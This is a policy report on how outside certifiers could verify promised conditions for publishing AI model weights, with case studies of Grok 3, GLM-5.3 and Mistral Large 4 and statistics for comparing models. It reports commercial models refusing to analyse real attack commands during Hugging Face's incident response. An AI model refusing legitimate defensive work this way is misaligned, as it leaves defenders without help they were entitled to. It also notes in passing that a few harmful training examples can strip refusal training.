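# Independent verification that conditions for opening model weights have been met

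## Release conditions and what it means to verify one

The weights of an AI model, such as the kind that runs a chatbot, are the numbers that training produces, stored in a very large file. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that define how the model behaves, because they set how it prioritises different parts of its input. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model or train it further to change its behaviour. Some developers publish the file on the internet, and their models have open weights. Others keep the file private and sell access, so customers send requests and receive answers without ever holding the model. A model whose weights the developer keeps private is a withheld model, whether or not the developer sells access to it.

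A developer can also withhold a model now and promise to publish it later. Mozilla's survey *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) labels this case "Weights promised, not shipped" and places it between "open" and "closed". Such a promise often depends on a release condition, a stated event or finding after which the developer says it will publish. Outsiders then rely on the developer both to acknowledge that the condition has been met and to publish. With independent verification, a certifier, meaning a person or body other than the developer, states whether the condition has been met, but outsiders still rely on the developer to publish.

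### Why publication is final, and why a developer might wait

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, points out that a developer can open a private model at any time, but nobody can close an open one. Once the weights are public, people copy them and pass them on. Özcan and colleagues write that open models come with "no undo button".

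The developer can also no longer see what people do with the model. OpenAI (2024) told a US government agency that it and Microsoft had disrupted state hacking groups that were abusing GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and argued that this would have been impossible if the groups could have run the models on their own hardware. Release also weakens safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but according to Tse and colleagues, a small number of harmful training examples can undo that training.

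A developer that plans to publish its weights eventually may want time first. OpenAI kept GPT-3 private in 2020 partly for the income from selling access and partly because misuse would be easier to respond to. Its 2024 comment drew a comparison with software security, where researchers who find a flaw withhold the details until defenders have had time to fix it. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a post by Thinking Machines, a US company that publishes its own models, argues that a model held back today can become less risky as the defences around it change.

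The reasons to publish weights still apply while a release is pending. Özcan and colleagues mention attracting outside developers and the belief that public scrutiny finds faults that internal testing misses. A promise to release on a set date or under set conditions serves some of these aims early, because people can plan around it. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, criticizes American open releases as one-off events that nobody can plan for. It proposes that leading developers commit to a predictable schedule, with an independent risk evaluation before each release, in return for protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security.

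### Four release conditions

The conditions that developers attach, or could attach, to a later release fall into four types.

- A delay condition holds when a stated period has passed. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, TechNode (2026) reported that the weights would follow in two weeks.
- A successor condition holds when the developer has shipped a newer model. Meta published Muse Spark Open soon after it launched Muse Wonder, a more advanced model that it keeps private, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, though the article describes a general practice and no advance promise.
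- A parity condition holds when models with open weights are about as capable as the withheld model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December 2026, and a developer could promise to publish its own model once an open one matched its score.
- A clean-record condition holds when the model has been deployed for some time without serious harm. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and says that the absence of significant misuse gave it the confidence to publish the full weights.

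These types take very different amounts of work to verify. A certifier can check most of a delay condition against a calendar. For a successor condition, the certifier has to decide what counts as a newer model, and for a parity condition, it needs a test on which to compare the models. A clean record is weak evidence unless someone has looked for the harm.

### Whether the condition holds, and whether release is safe

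A release condition can be met without release being safe, though people often treat meeting the condition as proof of safety. Whether the condition has been met is a matter of fact, although sometimes a hard one to establish. Judging whether release is safe means weighing future harm and benefit, and people with the same facts can disagree about it.

GLM-5.3 shows that verifying a release condition may not settle whether the release is safe. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on a German news site, dates the launch to 14 August and the release of the weights to 28 August, so anyone could have confirmed the two-week delay. A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, judged that the model's lax safeguards significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious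 actors. A certificate confirming the delay would have been correct, but it would not have helped determine whether they were right.

According to TechNode, Z.ai promised to release the weights "two weeks after launch following additional safety evaluation". A certifier would need to know whether it was vouching that two weeks had passed, that Z.ai had finished its evaluation, or that the evaluation showed the release to be acceptable. Confirming the second claim takes access to Z.ai's records, and the third is a judgement about safety. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.ai, state that the company published only after its safety evaluations and release preparations were complete.

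Arguments over safety are usually about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Tse and colleagues reason that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely repeats abilities that are cheap and easy to get elsewhere. Parity conditions rest on this reasoning, but equal capability does not guarantee low marginal risk. Before Thinking Machines published its model Inkling, it asked whether the release would add material risk beyond existing open models. It called a finding that the model did not advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. After internal and external testing, it concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

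Marginal risk also depends on who gains from the release. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models this by giving each group a rate λ at which it finds an adequate substitute for a withheld model. The capability that release adds for a group by time *t* is then *q*e^(−λ*t*), where *q* is how useful the model is to that group and e^(−λ*t*) is the chance that the group still has no substitute. If attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, and the model is equally useful to both, then after one year release adds 0.82*q* for attackers and 0.22*q* for defenders, about 3.7 times as much for attackers. With the rates swapped, defenders gain more. These rates are illustrative, and Commey stresses that nobody has measured the real ones. Tse and colleagues also warn that even minor increases in risk can compound across successive releases.

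A certifier does not have to judge whether release is safe. Whoever chose the release condition already made that judgement, well or badly. For example, someone who promises to release weights after two weeks is judging in advance that release will be acceptable by then. A certificate can cover only whether the condition was met, provided its wording does not lead readers to think it also covers safety.

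### From a claim to a decision

Verification starts with a precise claim and the evidence for it. A certifier examines the evidence and reports a finding, which then informs a decision. A weakness in an early step undermines every later one. A certifier can check the claim that "at least one downloadable model scores within two points of this withheld model on this test, with the same tools and the same budget," but "open models have caught up" is too vague to check. Thinking Machines leaves open what evidence should justify moving from one stage of access to the next, so a promise on those terms alone would give a certifier nothing definite to test.

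*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), which proposes outside audits of leading developers, assigns auditors two tasks: verifying what a company claims, and evaluating its systems and practices against standards. Checking a release condition belongs to the first task. Because AI systems change constantly, the paper proposes that each finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them fails. For a release condition, this protection ends when the weights are published. If a certifier learns a week before publication that its comparison rested on a faulty test, it can withdraw the finding and the developer can wait, but a withdrawal after publication has no effect on the weights. The developer still decides whether to release unless a contract or law takes that decision away.

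The certifier needs competence, independence and access, and verification fails if any one is missing. To verify a parity condition, for example, a tester must get each of the two models to show its full ability, which evaluators call elicitation. A tester who does this badly with the withheld model will underrate it and may announce parity too soon, even if the tester is honest and has complete access. Skill does not help if the certifier's next contract depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues write that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". They ask auditors to disclose financial ties and to observe cooling-off periods when moving between audit and industry jobs, and they want standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor.

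Access is the hardest of the three to obtain, because the developer controls it. Brundage and colleagues report that developers who admit outsiders to private information usually do so under individual contracts, and can shape the timing, scope and publication of the result. Even a skilled and independent certifier can then vouch only for what the developer chose to show. The proposal grades audits on four levels of assurance, according to how much they take on trust. Brundage and colleagues put the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level. Verifying a claim about private usage records requires access to private information, but a delay condition can be checked from public dates.

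### Why the developer's own word can mislead in both directions

Commey shows why a developer could just as well declare a condition met too late as too early, which is the usual worry. In the paper's model, a private laboratory maximises its profit minus a share χ of the harm that its release policy causes. When χ is small because others bear the harm, profit mostly determines the policy, and it can favour either private access or open release. Private access protects subscription revenue and a hold over users and their data. Open release can win a large following or undercut a competitor's paid product.

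This argument is theoretical and does not show that any particular company has acted this way, but it does predict how incentives could distort a developer's judgment of whether a condition has been met. A developer that earns well from a model whose weights it withholds has reason to find that open models have not quite caught up, and if the condition is vague, it can keep finding so indefinitely. A developer that wants more users has reason to call a deployment harmless after a brief look. A certifier therefore has to be as ready to report that a condition holds when the developer would prefer otherwise as to refuse a certificate that the developer wants.

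### The two errors and the bar for certifying

A certifier can err by certifying a condition that does not hold (a false certification) or by declining to certify one that does (a wrongful refusal). Evidence is rarely complete, so the certifier has to decide how confident to be before certifying.

Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence, that the condition holds. Call the cost of a false certification F and the cost of a wrongful refusal R, and count correct findings as costless. Certifying is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)F. Refusing is wrong with probability *p* and has an expected cost of *p*R. Certifying is the cheaper choice when (1 − *p*)F < *p*R, which rearranges to

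*p* > F/(F + R).

If the loss from a false certification (F) is nine times the loss from a wrongful refusal (R), the threshold for certifying is 90% confidence that the conditions have been met. With R at 1 and F at 9, a certifier that is 80% sure faces an expected loss of 1.8 from certifying and 0.8 from refusing, so it should refuse. At 95%, the expected losses are 0.45 and 0.95, so it should certify. The threshold depends only on the ratio of F to R. It is 50% when the two are equal and 99% when F is 99 times R.

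The rule does not specify F and R, and the same certifier may need different values for different conditions. Certifying on the twelfth day that a two-week delay is complete brings publication forward by two days, but certifying a clean record that hides a serious incident could lead to the permanent release of a dangerous model.

That permanence is the main reason to set F above R. The certifier can reconsider a refusal the next month, so R covers only the wait until then. F includes permanent losses, because weights released after a false certification cannot be recalled.

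The wait still causes some loss. Commey recounts how Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, investigated an intrusion into its own systems in July 2026. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack because the requests contained real attack commands, and the team finished the work on GLM-5.2, an open model that it ran itself. Commey acknowledges that one incident cannot show how often defenders meet this obstacle, but it illustrates the kind of loss that belongs in R.

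These losses add up when a certifier refuses repeatedly. Suppose that each quarter of needless waiting causes a loss of 1 and a false certification causes a loss of 9. Nine wrongful refusals in a row then do as much harm as one false certification. A 90% bar makes sense at each review if the next quarter will bring better evidence. If no better evidence is coming, and publication would stay valuable for nine more quarters, refusing now amounts to refusing for all nine, so R is also 9 and the bar falls to 50%. A certifier that refuses should therefore work out what it expects to learn by the next review. Commey recommends that every release memorandum define in advance what would reopen the decision, and suggests triggers such as new foreign open-weight models, a material fall in the cost of running models, or a failure to deploy promised protections.

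## Checking that a delay has run or a successor has shipped

Customers seem able to check delay and successor conditions themselves, without a certifier, because this requires no tests or private records. A developer names a date or launches a new model in public, and customers can then see whether the weights are available for download. Many developers publish on Hugging Face, where any visitor can see the files.

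Such a check works when a promise names a day, a file and a licence. Developers are seldom that exact, and people checking a looser promise can reasonably disagree about whether it was kept. On 6 October 2026 the French developer Mistral opened a preview of its model Mistral Large 4 and wrote that it would release the weights "by the end of the month". *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the date as 27 October, and Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company had confirmed it. The weights arrived on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), two days before the deadline in Mistral's own post but two days after the date given in the press.

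Those two days made little difference, but the same looseness can hide a delay of months. A promise can be loose about when the waiting period starts, what counts as a successor, which version the developer must publish, and on what terms.

### When the clock starts

A developer that promises weights "after six months" might count from its first internal use of the model, the first use by anyone outside, the announcement, general sale or the day of the promise. Outsiders cannot see when internal use began, and even public use can be hard to date. According to The Geek's *Китайская Z.ai открыла веса мощной ИИ-модели GLM-5.3*, GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller relative of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was tested before its launch under the name Ox Alpha, with no sign of who had made it. People outside the company were using the model, but only Z.ai could have connected the date of that use to GLM-5.3-Flash.

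Similarly, if the delay is counted from "general availability", a developer can postpone its start by continuing to call the model a preview, even while customers pay for it.

AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, is an older example. Google DeepMind described it in *Nature* on 8 May 2024 without publishing the code or the weights. Researchers objected, and several days later the company promised to release the model for academic use within six months. It did so on 11 November 2024, within six months of the promise but three days past six months from the paper. Scientists had to apply to the company for the weights and could use them only for non-commercial work, so the company kept its promise without releasing open weights in the sense used here.

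The simplest remedy is a calendar date. A developer that wants one rule for all its future models cannot give a date for each, so it needs a definition of launch that outsiders can apply. One candidate is the first day anyone outside the company could send the model a request, whatever the model was called at the time.

### Grok 3

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 in July 2025. In August it published the weights of an older model, Grok 2.5, as Çıtak (2025), in *xAI open sources Grok 2.5 model on Hugging Face*, reported on the 25th. In the same announcement, which Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* reproduces, Musk wrote that Grok 3 "will be made open source in about 6 months". The deadline depends on where the six months begin.

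| Start of the six months | End of the six months |
|---|---|
| Grok 3's launch, February 2025 | August 2025, the month of the promise |
| Grok 4's launch, July 2025 | January 2026 |
| Musk's post, August 2025 | Late February 2026 |
| Musk's second statement, February 2026 | August 2026 |

The third reading is the natural one. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* adopted it and told readers to expect the weights by February 2026. On 9 February, about two weeks before the six months ran out, LatestLY's *Grok 3 Model To Be Open Sourced by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reported that a user on X had asked Musk whether Grok 3 would be released openly. He answered "Yes" and gave no date. The article describes the release as coming "soon" and gives itself the highest rating for trustworthiness because LatestLY had checked Musk's account, but that check could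 confirm only that Musk had made the statement.

According to a community report from mid-2026, the weights were still unpublished some four months after the natural deadline. One user's report is weak evidence for most claims about a company, but anyone can check this one by looking for the files on xAI's Hugging Face page. That check is incomplete if the promise doesn't name a place of publication, since xAI could put the files somewhere else.

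The word "about" gives the developer some slack, but being four months late on a six-month promise is an overrun of two thirds. By the spring of 2026, a certifier could have reported, without any help from xAI, that the condition had been met and the weights had not been released. It would first have had to decide how much slack "about" allows, which Musk never specified.

When Musk promised to publish Grok 3's weights after six months, xAI had already replaced the model. Analytics India Magazine noted at the time that xAI had recently given free users limited access to Grok 4. If Musk had instead promised to publish the weights once xAI shipped a newer model, they would have been due at once.

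xAI did open something else in the meantime. On 15 July 2026 it published the code of Grok Build, a programming assistant that relies on the company's Grok 4.5 model. The parts listed in Infobae's *Elon Musk libera la herramienta de programación de Grok* (2026) are the assistant's core loop, its tools, its interface and its system of extensions, with no model weights among them. News that a company has "open-sourced" a product with the right brand name does not settle whether it has published a particular model.

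### What counts as a successor

Developers name their own models, so they can present a small change as a new generation or a large one as an update. In late July 2026, soon after the release of Grok 4.5, Musk announced that Grok 4.6 would follow in two weeks and Grok 4.7 in four. He gave no feature list or benchmark scores, according to NDTV Profit's *Open-Source Tesla, Starship Flight And More*. If xAI had promised to release the weights of Grok 4.5 once "the next model" shipped, they would have been due within two weeks on that schedule. A promise tied to "the next generation" might have let xAI wait until it chose to release a Grok 5.

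Reasonable definitions of a successor can give different results, as with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 has a higher version number and, on the company's own figures, much higher scores, including a rise from 4.6 to 28.3 on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of coding work in a command-line terminal. But My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* explains that Z.ai built it on the same base model, adding only more of the later training that shapes a model's skills. GLM-5.3 would therefore count as a successor under a definition based on names or scores, but not under one that requires a newly trained base model.

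Whether GLM-5.3-Flash counts as a successor to GLM-5.2 is also unclear. It has 320 billion parameters, against roughly 750 billion for GLM-5.3, but Cloudflare's *Z.ai GLM-5.3 Flash now available on Workers AI* (2026) says it beats GLM-5.2 across benchmarks and real work at a lower price. Someone who thinks of a successor as the next flagship would exclude it, while a customer who uses GLM-5.2 for coding might well see it as the replacement. When a company changes the name altogether, as Meta did with Muse Spark and Muse Wonder, outsiders can't even use the version number as a guide.

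A developer can often influence whether and when a condition is met. To hold weights back, it can call each new model an update, keep its strongest model for internal use, or extend a preview. If the condition requires a year on sale, the developer can retire the model in the eleventh month. To publish sooner than the condition was meant to allow, it can ship a minor revision under a new number. Commey argues that private developers can profit from delay or from early release, which is a reason to expect attempts at both. A certifier that only checks whether "a successor has shipped" by the developer's own definitions would accept all of these moves.

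One way to limit this is to define a successor by its score on a public ranking that someone other than the developer maintains. The old and new models' scores must come from the same edition of the test, and Mistral's figures illustrate why. Its preview model scored 49.8% on the Coding Agent Index, an average of three tests run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, with individual scores of 61.7%, 59.4% and 28.3%. The released model scored 48%, even though its result on the third test had risen to 41%. If the index still averages the same three tests, the other two scores must have dropped from a total of about 121 points to about 103. Three weeks of further training seems unlikely to have made the model that much worse at coding. The preview's scores came from private runs before Artificial Analysis launched its testing software, and the set-up may have changed in between.

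### What GLM-5.3's repository can settle

Z.ai said it would use the two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3's weights for further safety evaluation and hardening, so the release date limits how long that work could have lasted. Publication on 28 August gives the full fourteen days from launch, and an earlier date would leave less time.

Sources give different dates for GLM-5.3's release. Featherless, a company that hosts open models, lists it as published on 25 August. ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reported on 29 August that Z.ai had opened the weights the previous evening, which matches KIberblick's date of 28 August.

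Hugging Face's record of the repository, the folder that holds the model's files, explains the difference fairly well. The repository's identifier begins with 6a8d396a. In the usual format for such identifiers, the first eight characters are a base-16 count of the seconds from the start of 1970 to the moment of creation. Here the count is 1,787,640,170, or 06:42 UTC on 25 August 2026. A developer can create a private repository, upload hundreds of gigabytes over several days and only then make it public. Most likely, Z.ai created the repository on 25 August and opened it on 28 August, and Featherless picked up the creation date.

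So a creation date can mislead a careful certifier. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2* uses one to date the release of the previous model to 16 June 2026, which matched Z.ai's own announcement. The same method would date GLM-5.3's release three days too early. The safest evidence is a dated record that somebody other than the developer made at the time, such as an archived copy of the public page or a log of the first successful download. Anyone can make one if they know beforehand which page to watch.

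The other half of Z.ai's promise, the safety evaluation, is harder to verify. ITHome quotes the company as saying it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation before publishing. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* concludes that Z.ai kept its promise, but attributes the account of the evaluation to the company and warns that the published security results are not an independent certification. The assurance from Tse and colleagues is no more independent. None of these sources provides an outside check that the evaluation was finished. The release of the weights on 28 August doesn't show this either, because Z.ai could have released them that day even if the evaluation had stopped after one day.

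Z.ai could easily have made part of this checkable. If it had published a list of planned tests on 14 August, readers could have compared it with a report on 28 August and seen which results were missing. It had already done something similar for one part of its security work. My Big Plunge reports that Z.ai found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects and set up a public ledger to track their disclosure. At launch, 53 of its findings were public. Z.ai could have tied the release to that ledger, for example by promising the weights once the affected projects had fixed a stated share of the serious flaws. Unlike a promise of "hardening", that condition would give outsiders something to count, and they could confirm individual entries with the projects.

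### Which version, and on what terms

Mistral released the weights of an improved model rather than the one it had previewed. After 6 October, it continued for three more weeks with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and feedback. This raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 28% to 41%. Most users were probably glad of the change, and Clubic had warned that the preview was not quite the final version.

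The change matters more to a certifier. During October, Mistral also had cybersecurity companies, selected partners and state authorities red-team the model, which means deliberately trying to make it misbehave. They used a version with looser moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. Training continued during the tests, so a finding from the first week applied to a weaker model than the one Mistral published. The later version also refused slightly more malicious cyber requests, about 97% compared with 95%, which is somewhat reassuring, though both figures come from Mistral.

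Names do not identify versions reliably either. Musk announced the release of Grok 2.5, but the files on Hugging Face are named Grok 2, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. In March 2024, xAI published the raw base model of Grok-1, without the further training that fits a model for a specific task, according to Engadget's *You can now download and tweak Grok 2.5 for yourself*. That file would arguably fulfil a promise to publish "Grok-1", but it would disappoint anyone who expected a working chatbot. Repositories can also change after release. Z.ai last modified the one for GLM-5.3 on 4 September, a week after publication. The edit may have been minor, but a certifier should record the exact state of the repository it examined.

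Licences can further restrict a release. xAI's licence for Grok 2 prohibits using the model to develop or train other large AI models. Journalists disagree about whether it allows commercial use. The Decoder says it does, within xAI's guidelines, while Beebom calls the licence non-commercial.

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the material. It gave GLM-5.3 a licence of its own, although GLM-5.3-Flash kept the MIT terms. ITHome reports that users may run, modify and commercially use GLM-5.3, but an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before selling access to it. According to IlSoftware.it, Z.ai conducts the review itself. After the two-week delay, a large cloud company therefore still had to meet a second condition before selling access, and Z.ai decides when that condition is met.

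### A wording that any reader could check

A developer could avoid nearly all of these disputes with a few more sentences. The example below combines a delay with a successor condition; its dates, 60-day period and licence are only illustrative.

> We will publish the weights of Model M by 23:59 UTC on 1 March 2028, or by the end of the 60th day after the first successor ships, whichever comes first. "Model M" means the files whose SHA-256 fingerprints appear below. A successor is any newer model of ours, under any name, that scores higher than M on the same edition of the named public index. It ships on the first day that anyone outside our company can use it, even as a preview. "Publish" means that anyone can download the files from our public Hugging Face page, without applying to us, under the MIT licence. Withdrawing M from sale does not change these dates.

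A SHA-256 fingerprint is a short code that a standard program computes from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the fingerprint, so a reader can download the weights, compute their fingerprint and compare it with the one in the promise. Publishing the fingerprint in advance is a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the contents of the file without revealing them.

"Whichever comes first" means that the developer cannot withhold M indefinitely by keeping its next model private. If the index closes or never ranks the new model, the weights are still due on 1 March 2028. The words "under any name" cover models tested anonymously, though outsiders may learn only later that such a model belonged to the developer. Because the 60 days run from the day the model first appeared, the deadline may already have passed when they find out.

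If this wording had been applied to Grok 3 in August 2025, Grok 4 would have counted as a successor from its launch in July, provided it ranked higher, and Grok 3's weights would have been due in September. Mistral could not have used the wording unchanged, because on 6 October it did not yet have its final file. A developer that is still training can promise to publish the fingerprint on the day training stops and the weights a stated number of days later. Testers would then know which model to examine during the wait.

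A reader cannot tell from the fingerprint whether customers were using the same file while M was on sale. The developer could publish the fingerprint of a weaker model on the first day and later release that model. Ruling this out before release requires access to the developer's systems.

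## Checking that open models have caught up with the withheld one

Outsiders may be unable to verify a parity condition, even when the promise specifies the test and how close the scores must be. Verification requires comparing the withheld model with open ones. Anyone can download an open model and test its full capabilities, but only the developer and those it gives access can test the full capabilities of the withheld model.

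CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) illustrates how uneven this access is. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a US government body that tests AI models. It downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers without needing Z.ai's permission. It reached the American models through cloud services. For three of them (Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5), it used versions without system-level safeguards, the filters around a model that block dangerous requests. The public versions have those filters.

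Outsiders cannot test a withheld model that the developer keeps for internal use. If the developer sells access to the model, customers can test the version they buy, but filters may lower its score.

### What can distort the comparison

A score is usually a lower bound on what a model can do, because a better prompt, more attempts or fewer refusals might have raised it. A certifier may therefore wrongly certify parity if it elicits the withheld model poorly, or wrongly deny certification if it elicits the open model poorly. If it is more worried about wrongly certifying parity, it should put the most effort into eliciting the withheld model, for which it also most needs the developer's help.

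Safeguards can make a withheld model look weaker than it is. If a filter blocks a request to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, the test records a failure even if the model could have written it. The open model may not be blocked in this way. For example, GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI used to test its safeguards. A tester using the public versions could therefore find the two models equally capable even though the withheld one is far stronger without its filters.

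The unfiltered version is the one that matters for release, since anyone who downloads the weights can run them without filters. Tse and colleagues want the capability levels that trigger extra precautions to be more conservative for open models than for private ones, because restricted access reduces some of the risk from private models. Even CAISI did not compare the models at full strength, because it tested only versions with their refusal training intact.

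Poor elicitation can also make open models look weaker than they are. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt, enough to decide whether a model meets a parity condition with a five-point margin. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledged in its July 2026 comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that it had made no special effort to elicit the open models and had probably underrated them slightly.

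Many testers pay another company to run an open model for them. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that a degraded service can make open models look further behind than they are. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 itself, with the settings Z.ai recommends, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to rule out errors in its set-up. A certifier could make the same check on a withheld model if the developer supplied its past results and the set-up used to get them.

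A model can also score well because its developer trained it on the test questions or on close copies of them. In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model. It scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of programming problems, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, the scores were 44% and 60%. SWE-bench Verified involves fixing reported bugs and PortBench involves translating tools into another programming language, so earlier exposure may not fully explain why the gap is wider on PortBench. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

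Keeping the questions secret is harder with a withheld model, because the certifier normally has to send them to servers that the developer controls. A certifier that repeats the comparison every quarter needs new questions each time, or a guarantee that the developer will not keep the old ones.

A developer can get a convenient result without falsifying scores, through its choice of tests and how the models are set up. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro was about level with models that were two months old, while CAISI found it about eight months behind. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI measured it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. These developers had reason to make their open models look strong. A developer that would rather keep its weights private can favour tests on which open models lag, and one that wants to publish could give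 the certifier a poor set-up for its own model. CAISI limited its own discretion in the DeepSeek evaluation by committing to a set of tests in advance. A certifier can also fix the prompts, tools and spending limits before it tests either model.

### How many tasks the comparison needs

Even a fair comparison carries some chance error, because a test contains only a sample of the tasks that a model could face. Suppose that two models each attempt *n* separate tasks once and that each succeeds with probability *p*. The standard error of the difference between their scores is

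√(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. With 70 tasks per model and success near 70%, the standard error is √(0.42/70), or 7.7 points, and the interval is about plus or minus 15 points. Narrowing it to plus or minus 5 points takes 0.42 × (1.96/0.05)², or about 645 tasks per model. Tripling the precision takes nine times as many tasks.

Giving both models the same tasks narrows the interval, because both tend to fail the hard ones. If the correlation between their results is *r*, the interval's width is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). At a correlation of 0.5, 70 tasks give about plus or minus 11 points and 323 tasks give plus or minus 5. Repeating each task also removes some of the noise, but it doesn't replace a larger set of tasks.

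The certifier also has to decide how to use the interval when judging whether the condition is met. Suppose the withheld model scores 70% and the open one 60%, on 70 tasks each. The lead is 10 points, with an interval from −6 to 26. A certifier that declares parity whenever the lead is not statistically significant would declare it here, although the withheld model could be 26 points ahead. Under that rule, a smaller test makes parity easier to declare because it widens the interval.

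Epoch AI uses a rule of this kind to estimate how far open models trail. It repeatedly resamples its test results and counts an open model as having plausibly caught up if that model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag is four months under this rule, and six months if the open model's central estimate has to be strictly higher. Epoch AI's rule is reasonable for describing a trend, but the choice between the two rules would move a release date by two months.

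A stricter certifier could require the whole interval to lie below the permitted lead. With a five-point margin and 645 tasks per model, that certifier would wrongly refuse about half the time when the two models were equal, because the interval would fit under the margin only when the open model happened to score higher. Certifying equal models four times out of five would take about 1,300 tasks per model, and few tests are that large. The tests CAISI used include 489 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, 285 challenges in a cybersecurity set and 41 software flaws in ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing. A promise with a five-point margin may therefore be impossible to verify for the most dangerous skills.

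### What a certifier could truthfully state

To be true, a certificate has to make a narrower claim than "open models have caught up". The example below is invented. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes.

From 1 to 14 March 2028 we gave Model M and the open model N 700 tasks each, drawn at random from the same unpublished set of programming tasks. Both had the same tools and the same token limit. The developer switched off M's filters for us. M solved 490 tasks and N solved 476. M led by 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3 points behind to 7 points ahead. We tested no other abilities, and another team might have got higher scores from either model.

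If the promise was to publish M once an open model came within five points, the central estimate of the lead meets that condition, but the interval extends beyond five points. A certifier with no prior view about the size of the lead could put the probability that it is under five points at about 89%. That is just short of the 90% required when a false certification is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal. The 89% accounts only for sampling error, so any doubt about whether the certifier saw M's full ability would lower it.

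### Different tests give different dates

Outside measurements mostly report the gap as a lag, the time between the release of a withheld model and the release of an open model that matches it. Several lag figures exist for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.4 using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a ranking that combines many tests.

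AISI gave each model 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Only eight of the tasks were at expert level. It also tested each model on simulated networks. One of these tests was a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, and each model got ten runs at it.

CAISI combined its tests into a single scale, using a method developed for scoring students' exams. The method models the probability that model *i* solves task *j* as 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)), where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty, both estimated from the test results. The abilities are then rescaled so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task.

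| Source | Test | Withheld model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI | Combined cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| CAISI | Combined general tests | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
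| AISI | Simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

If Anthropic had promised to publish the weights of Claude Opus 4.6 once an open model matched it, a certifier using AISI's short tasks would have declared the condition met in June 2026, but one using AISI's simulated attack would not have. AISI considers the simulated attack weaker evidence because AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or long-range planning. Together, the two results give AISI's headline estimate that open models lag by 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

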